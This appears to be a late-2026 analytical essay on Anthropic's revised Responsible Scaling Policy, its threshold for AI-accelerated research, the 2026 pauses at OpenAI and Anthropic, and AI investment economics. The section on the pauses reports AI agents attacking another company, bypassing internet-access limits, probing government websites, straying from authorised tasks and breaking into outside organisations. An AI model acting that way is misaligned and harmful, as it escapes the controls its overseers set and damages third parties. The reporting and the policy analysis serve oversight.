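Anthropic calls its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the early versions, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of this system.

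The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, but instead of relying on a series of levels with fixed requirements, it now has to make a strong argument that the risks are low. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it doesn't treat as firm commitments.

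One of these goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of 1 January 2027, and reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed the work on 6 October 2026. A goal this specific is easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the goal.

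Anthropic's main reason for the change was that its tests no longer gave clear results. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company's models pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

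This is a problem for a policy that includes pauses. If every new model passes the exam in the table, a company that acts unless it can rule out danger will have to act every time. It can leave classifiers running, but it can't pause for every model. The delay in getting trial results matters less than it seems. Although little can be learned about newer models from a trial showing that an old one is safe, evidence that the old one is dangerous is good evidence that more capable models are too, unless they have better safeguards.

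Anthropic also pointed out that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. In terms of the formula, it thought a lone pause would prevent only a small share of the harm.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. These caveats make the change less surprising, but they also mean the earlier promise to pause was weaker than many readers had thought.

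Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change in policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the old levels mattered because they obliged Anthropic to take the required measures, even if they proved expensive, or admit that it had not. He objects that the new policy requires nothing before a release, and that a company can always find an argument to convince itself. He also criticises Anthropic for dropping its checks for cyberattacks and for radiological and nuclear weapons, and he reads the policy as committing the company to hold back only while it is in the lead.

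Zvi's criticism of the procedure is stronger than his case for keeping the old levels. Anthropic was right that an automatic pause makes little sense when the test that triggers it can't separate safe models from dangerous ones. But it could have let outside reviewers judge the ambiguous results before a release. Under the new policy, Anthropic's leaders decide whether their own argument is strong enough, just when a delay would hurt the company most. Grace's advice about building a fire alarm was to decide on the response long before then. The policy has also kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

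### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. The 2025 versions of the policy had two such thresholds: one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and one for a model that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capabilities.

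The wording that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes from the current policy is more demanding about people and more detailed about speed. Anthropic can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it by doubling the pace of progress, which means making "as much progress in one year" as the baseline rate would bring in two. The doubling counts only under these conditions:

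- Progress must be fast compared with both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, so a forecast can be enough. The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would have a smaller effect.

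Testers could check whether a model can replace researchers by giving it the researchers' work to do. Judging how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is much harder, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without it.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic first argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had built, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR, the outside reviewer, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

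The survey covered 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If a tenth of all staff believed the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have a 19% chance of including none of them.

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not made the strong argument its policy requires. The review came after the model's release, so it couldn't have affected the decision to release it.

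In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR then calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, but this estimate was too rough to show on its own whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of two. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

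METR's larger study, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the study and the policy (quoted by Zvi). Anthropic had told investors three days earlier that it might do so imminently. On 9 November, it wrote that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future research.

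Critics such as nostalgebraist doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. They may be right, but Anthropic could still have reached the threshold. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, so critics would have to rule out a substantial role for AI to show that Anthropic had not met this condition. They have a better argument on the condition about future acceleration, since a one-off improvement in training would not keep making progress faster.

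Deciding based on expectations lets a company act earlier. Test scores show how well past research worked, so a company that waits for them will notice a speed-up late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If its security measures take months to build, it needs to decide before the scores arrive.

The disadvantage is that outsiders have little to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public study. Chan and Huamani report that on 5 November Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised an analysis within weeks that would cover where the company stands against the policy. In the filing, Anthropic gave its conclusion first and promised further reports. By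 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

Crossing the threshold does not trigger a pause. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by its staff and AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and an internal jailbreak-finding method like the one on its roadmap. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

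These are mostly monitoring and security measures, which even a quite uncertain forecast can justify. The exact date still matters because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps by the time it reached the threshold. It finished its jailbreak-finding method in October, which was in time if it reached the threshold in November but almost three months late if it did so by 15 July.

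### What led to the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause in August 2026 followed the logic of an if-then commitment. The company could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, so it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

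Incidents led to most of OpenAI's other pauses. The company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company during a test, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused more training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed this pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access, while AP linked it to agents that had probed government websites.

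OpenAI also shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company did not wait for an accident with customers.

Anthropic also held back work after incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In August, it described halting outside cyber tests and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November, it announced that it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. But Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted this delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the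 time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei justified the wait with a forecast that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, although it can't yet. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait would slow research only slightly. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days, and each new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so they lose 10% of 14 days, or about a day and a half of progress. With a 60-day wait, they would lose six days. The wait may be more useful for testing a model before it affects the next one than for slowing research.

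Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check whether it keeps to the 14-day wait if it lets them see how its researchers use each model.

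Pauses can also set a company back by much more than six weeks. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has therefore accepted a serious commercial loss at least once, so the small burden of the 14-day rule doesn't show that it would refuse a larger one.

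The incidents gave both companies direct evidence that their controls had failed, and staff could act on it without settling how soon transformative AI would arrive. However, a company that relies on incidents learns about a weakness only after an AI system has exploited it, and the next failure may be harder to contain. Anthropic's November measures avoid that problem, but they rest on a forecast that outsiders cannot fully examine.

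Amodei wrote in the same November essay that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that building it safely was impossible. That is a much bigger commitment than a six-week delay, but he did not name a capability or test that would trigger it, so outsiders could not tell when the company should stop.

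## How investors decide on the same forecasts

A company can justify testing a model by saying that the model might be dangerous. The claim that AI might transform the economy is much less useful to an investor, because it could come true and she could still lose money. Her return depends on how much customers buy, when they buy and which company they buy from.

People often forget that an investor could be right about the demand for AI but own shares in a company that others had overtaken. Shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Grandhi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that over 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue had come from models less than six months old. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can leave when a rival's model improves.

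### The newsvendor rule

AI companies have to order computing capacity before they know how much of it customers will want, just as a newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before she knows how many people will want one. Economists call the solution to this problem the newsvendor rule.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 3 if customers use it. If the chance that they use it is q, the expected profit is 3q − 1, so the company should buy the unit when q is above one third. This is the earlier break-even formula applied to one unit at a time. Customers need each additional unit only if demand is higher, so q falls as the company buys more, and the company should stop buying when q reaches one third.

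Suppose demand has a 30% chance of being 100 units, a 25% chance of being 200, a 30% chance of being 400 and a 15% chance of being 1,000. Demand would reach 1,000 only if AI transformed the economy. Each unit the company buys beyond the first 200, up to 400, has a 45% chance of being needed, and each unit beyond 400 has a 15% chance. The company should buy 400, although it will probably leave at least half of them idle.

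Delay makes capacity less valuable. Suppose each unit earns 1 a year for three years and is then obsolete. If customers come a year late, the unit earns only 2. With an even chance of such a delay, it earns 2.5 on average, and the threshold rises to 40%. Borrowing also raises the threshold, because interest adds to the cost.

| Situation | Cost of a unit | Average earnings if used | Chance of use needed | Units to buy |
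|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay or debt | 1 | 3 | 33% | 400 |
| Even chance of a year's delay | 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 400 |
| Debt with interest of 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 40% | 400 |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.5 | 48% | 200 |

Neither problem changes the order by itself, but together they halve it.

The rule leaves out the cost of bankruptcy. If the company in the first row has no reserves, buys 400 units and meets demand of only 100, it earns 300, can't pay its bills and fails. It could survive that outcome with 300 units. The last 100 units add 35 to its expected profit but bring a 30% chance of bankruptcy. If the rest of the company's future is worth more than about 117, it should stop at 300. A rival with the same forecast and 100 in the bank could safely buy all 400.

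### Amodei's answer to Patel

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing capacity. Amodei had just said he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to two years away, or maybe three. He was 95–99% confident it would come within ten years.

Amodei replied that he was less sure when the revenue would come. Trillions of dollars might start to arrive a year or two after the technology, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. But a company has to reserve data centres a year or two in advance.

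Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and it had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save him from bankruptcy. The same would happen if growth was fivefold instead of tenfold. (Two years of fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion, a quarter of what he would need.)

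Amodei had therefore bought enough capacity for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for continued tenfold growth. He accepted some risk of having too little and some risk of having too much. Patel objected that a competitor might buy the full trillion. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first.

Patel also thought that Amodei's purchases would suit somebody who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to see how revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030. His forecast is consistent with his purchases, because a company that fails if it buys a year too early has to be cautious even when it is confident about the decade. But Patel is right that the purchases would also suit the slower forecast, so outsiders can't tell from their size which forecast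 the buyer believes.

Amodei's simplified account of the industry happens to use the ratio in the example above. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing, and half of it serves customers who pay $150 billion. The other half trains new models. If fewer customers come, the company has more capacity for research, so unsold capacity isn't worthless. Suppose an unsold unit is worth 0.5 to researchers. The threshold then falls from a third to

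(1 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 20%

That makes a larger order more attractive, but a company could still go bankrupt, because research results may not bring in revenue in time to pay this year's bills. That also makes profits hard to interpret. Amodei said AI companies make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it.

### What companies are spending and earning

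The four largest data-centre operators have raised their spending plans since January. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts of 2026 capital spending, much of which goes on chips and data centres.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
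| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald writes an analyst's blog, but the October figures are the companies' own, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. Actual spending is a little less certain. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion in the first nine months, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), from a Turkish financial site, counts $496.7 billion, presumably because the two sources define spending differently. On the lower count, the companies invested almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over.

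Sales are also growing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Both figures include ordinary cloud services, so they overstate the revenue from AI.

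Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to demand for AI itself, and the company faces legal penalties if its prospectus is false. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. That is an annual rate of about $68 billion, which put Anthropic ahead of the tenfold path Amodei had described. But 47% quarterly growth is only about 4.7-fold a year. If growth stayed at that rate, a company that had bought capacity for tenfold growth would face the trouble he feared.

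Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could survive a bad year. The other $826 billion falls due later, and Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments without fixed amounts.

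The prospectus also shows a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. This is a poor measure of how the business is doing, because most of it is an accounting charge recorded when notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value along with the company. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

### What interest rates say about belief

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That price would make sense both to investors who were sure Anthropic was worth $2 trillion and to investors who saw a one in five chance that it was worth $10 trillion and otherwise nothing. A share price combines the probability of success with the size of the reward, so it doesn't reveal either.

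Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to judge whether investors expect transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises their reasoning. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. High real rates could therefore be a sign of either belief, and low rates would suggest that investors hold neither. In support, Chow and his colleagues found that countries with faster growth, or higher expectations of it, tend to have higher medium-term real rates.

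In a simple version of the theory, the real rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters. If γ is 2 and investors come to expect growth of 5% instead of 2%, the real rate should rise by 6 percentage points. Greater uncertainty lowers the rate, because worried people save more.

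An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this kind of reasoning to argue that investors gave transformative AGI a low probability. But low rates are weak evidence about whether investors think the chance is 1% or 10%. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, and there is a 10% chance that money will be worthless by then, through extinction or extreme abundance. That possibility can lower the bond's price by at most 10%, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly return over the 30 years. An effect that small is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore still good evidence that bond investors don't regard the change as nearly certain.

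### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed when investors got news about AI, so they didn't have to interpret the level of rates. They looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the theory above, impressive new models should have raised the yields (yearly returns) on US government bonds. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

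To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured yields around those dates. They also ran a test that kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time. Finally, they split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI had moved earlier, as it did around 17 of them, or later, as it did around 13.

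| Releases | Test | p-value, 15 trading days either side | p-value, 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast came closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast came closer | Shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast receded | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's other assumptions held. These figures account for the number of bonds Andrews and Farboodi examined. The evidence for an effect looks fairly strong over the shorter period and after good news about AI, but much weaker over the longer period. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap substantially. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping some combinations of two or three removed the statistical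 significance.

It is harder to explain why yields fell. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of growth or almost 3 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi admit that these numbers may seem surprisingly large. The abstract of their 2025 version gave only this kind of explanation, but by July 2026 they discussed several rival explanations at much greater length.

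Bond yields could fall even if investors expected AI to speed up overall growth. AI might make shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less, or its gains might go to wealthy households, which save more of their income and so push yields down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents by Howard Kung, James Paron and a coauthor, also questions whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations, since faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price hardly changed. The asset manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower rates for some years, both because people save more as a precaution and because investors expect public finances to improve.

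Daniel Björkegren extended the test in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download. This may support explanations based on who gets the profits.

These studies give some reason to think that bond investors take the possibility of large economic effects seriously, but they don't show how likely investors think those effects are. They also weaken the argument from low interest rates, because if good news about AI can push rates down, low rates aren't clear evidence that investors expect little from AI.

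### Investing heavily without expecting transformation

Spending is no better as a measure of belief. If the company in the newsvendor example gave transformation no chance and moved that 15% to a demand of 400 units, it would still buy 400. But if a used unit earned 10 instead of 3, the threshold would be 10%, and the company that gave transformation a 15% chance would buy all 1,000. A large order can therefore come from a firm that expects ordinary growth or from one that sees a small chance of a very large reward.

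Companies also invest to protect what they already have. According to Finance.ua, Google's managers acknowledge that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links. If people are going to replace search with chatbots, Google may do better to own the chatbot they use, even if the investment looks poor compared with keeping the old business. Anthropic has a similar worry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

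Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who use a model to infer from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that the companies expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it. This inference is weaker if more of the spending is defensive.

### Stages and hedges

Investors can also bet less on a forecast at once by investing in stages, which keeps open the option to stop. According to the investment blog InterCapital, which cites a SpaceX prospectus, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The total could reach $45 billion, but Anthropic can leave the contract with 90 days' notice, so it is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. However, SpaceX can leave on the same terms, perhaps when computing is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

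Lenders also provide money in stages. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility for Anthropic, disclosed in Amazon's quarterly report, that becomes available as Amazon delivers promised computing capacity. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to borrow for machines that don't exist yet, but the arrangement doesn't protect anyone if the machines arrive on time and there aren't customers for them.

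A hedge is an investment that pays off when something else goes badly. Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take her job, and she can buy a share that would be worth 80 in that case and nothing otherwise. The share is worth 8 on average, but she might sensibly pay 10 for it, as she would for insurance. If many people did this, AI shares would be expensive because people feared AI, not because they expected good returns. Andrews and Farboodi cite a related argument by Andrew Chen that hedging may raise share prices as AI advances. No share can hedge against extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the payoff.

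### Whether AI is a bubble

Investors who think AI is a bubble point first to cash flow. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had a surplus of $36 billion. The four big tech companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian site LaC News24, repeats Bank of America's estimates that spending by large data-centre companies will reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them $163 billion short. A bank's forecast relayed by a regional news site is weak evidence, but it fits the trend.

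Critics also have reason to distrust some of the demand. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and several supply it with chips or computing. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales even though nobody outside the industry has paid for AI.

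But that can't explain most of Anthropic's revenue. Nearly 12,000 customers each spend over $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and none accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months. Grandhi also calculates that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing between April and June, compared with 40 cents in early 2025. Mowshowitz adds that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had most of the money it had ever raised.

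These replies are strong arguments against the claim that nobody wants AI, but weaker ones against the claim that companies have bought too much capacity. If each further unit earned $2.08, the newsvendor rule would require a 48% chance of using it, rather than a one-in-three chance. This is only a rough guide, because $2.08 is an average that includes research, and the next unit may earn less. Anthropic's revenue also shows that customers want its current models, not that they will want $895 billion worth of computing.

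High share prices may partly support themselves. In Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, the gains go mostly to people who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes future profits more valuable today and keeps share prices and investment high. Such prices can be reasonable, but the process could presumably reverse if the gains stopped.

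A crash wouldn't refute the forecasts of transformative AI. Investors in internet companies lost huge sums after 2000, but the internet still changed much of the economy. Similarly, people who built data centres expecting transformative AI by 2028 could lose everything if it arrives in 2040. A boom wouldn't confirm the forecasts either, because AI could make investors rich without changing society as much as the industrial revolution did.

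### Who bears the loss

Shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre for 100, with 10 from shareholders and 90 from lenders. The data centre has a 20% chance of earning 300 and otherwise earns nothing. It earns 60 on average, which is less than the 100 it costs, so it is a bad investment. But if the interest is negligible, shareholders have a 20% chance of keeping 210, which is worth 42 on average for a stake of 10. The lenders get back only 18 of their 90 on average. Raising the interest rate wouldn't help, because even the whole 300 would be worth only 60 on average. They will make the loan only if they misjudge the odds or expect someone else to cover their losses.

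Lenders now have a great deal at stake. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Those lenders are fairly safe because the companies can repay them from other businesses. Loans that depend directly on AI demand are riskier. The share-trading firm Augment Pulse describes a reported deal, which it could not confirm had closed, in which a separate company would borrow to buy roughly $36 billion of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' later value for the safest lenders. Such a deal might spread losses to people who never bought an AI share, because if Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would own many used chips when few people wanted them.

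Ordinary savers take on some of this risk too. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares, whatever their customers think of AI. Workers can lose whether the investments succeed or not. According to Finance.ua, Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to save money while it was spending heavily on data centres.

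The public could suffer much larger losses than any investor. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) quotes the first risk in the prospectus, which is that Anthropic's models may take "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Suppose a project is worth 50 to investors on average but has a 2% chance of doing 5,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is 100, so the project should not go ahead. But if the company has to pay for the damage and owns only 500, it expects to pay 10 and will still go ahead.

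Making companies liable is useful for harms they can afford to pay for, but it isn't enough for catastrophes. Regulators need rules that apply before a catastrophe occurs, such as required safeguards or compulsory insurance from an insurer that can pay the claims. Investors' willingness to fund a project is not evidence that it is safe for anyone else.

Financial regulators can do their job without deciding when transformative AI will arrive. They can ask banks, insurers and pension funds what they would lose if demand came a year late, and make companies disclose leases and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets. This costs little, and a lender that couldn't survive a year's delay is at risk even if forecasters are right about the decade in which transformative AI arrives.

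Lenders' main danger is that AI will disappoint, but the public may be in more danger if it succeeds. A government that closed its AI testing agency after a stock-market crash would be using evidence about the danger to lenders to dismiss the danger to the public.
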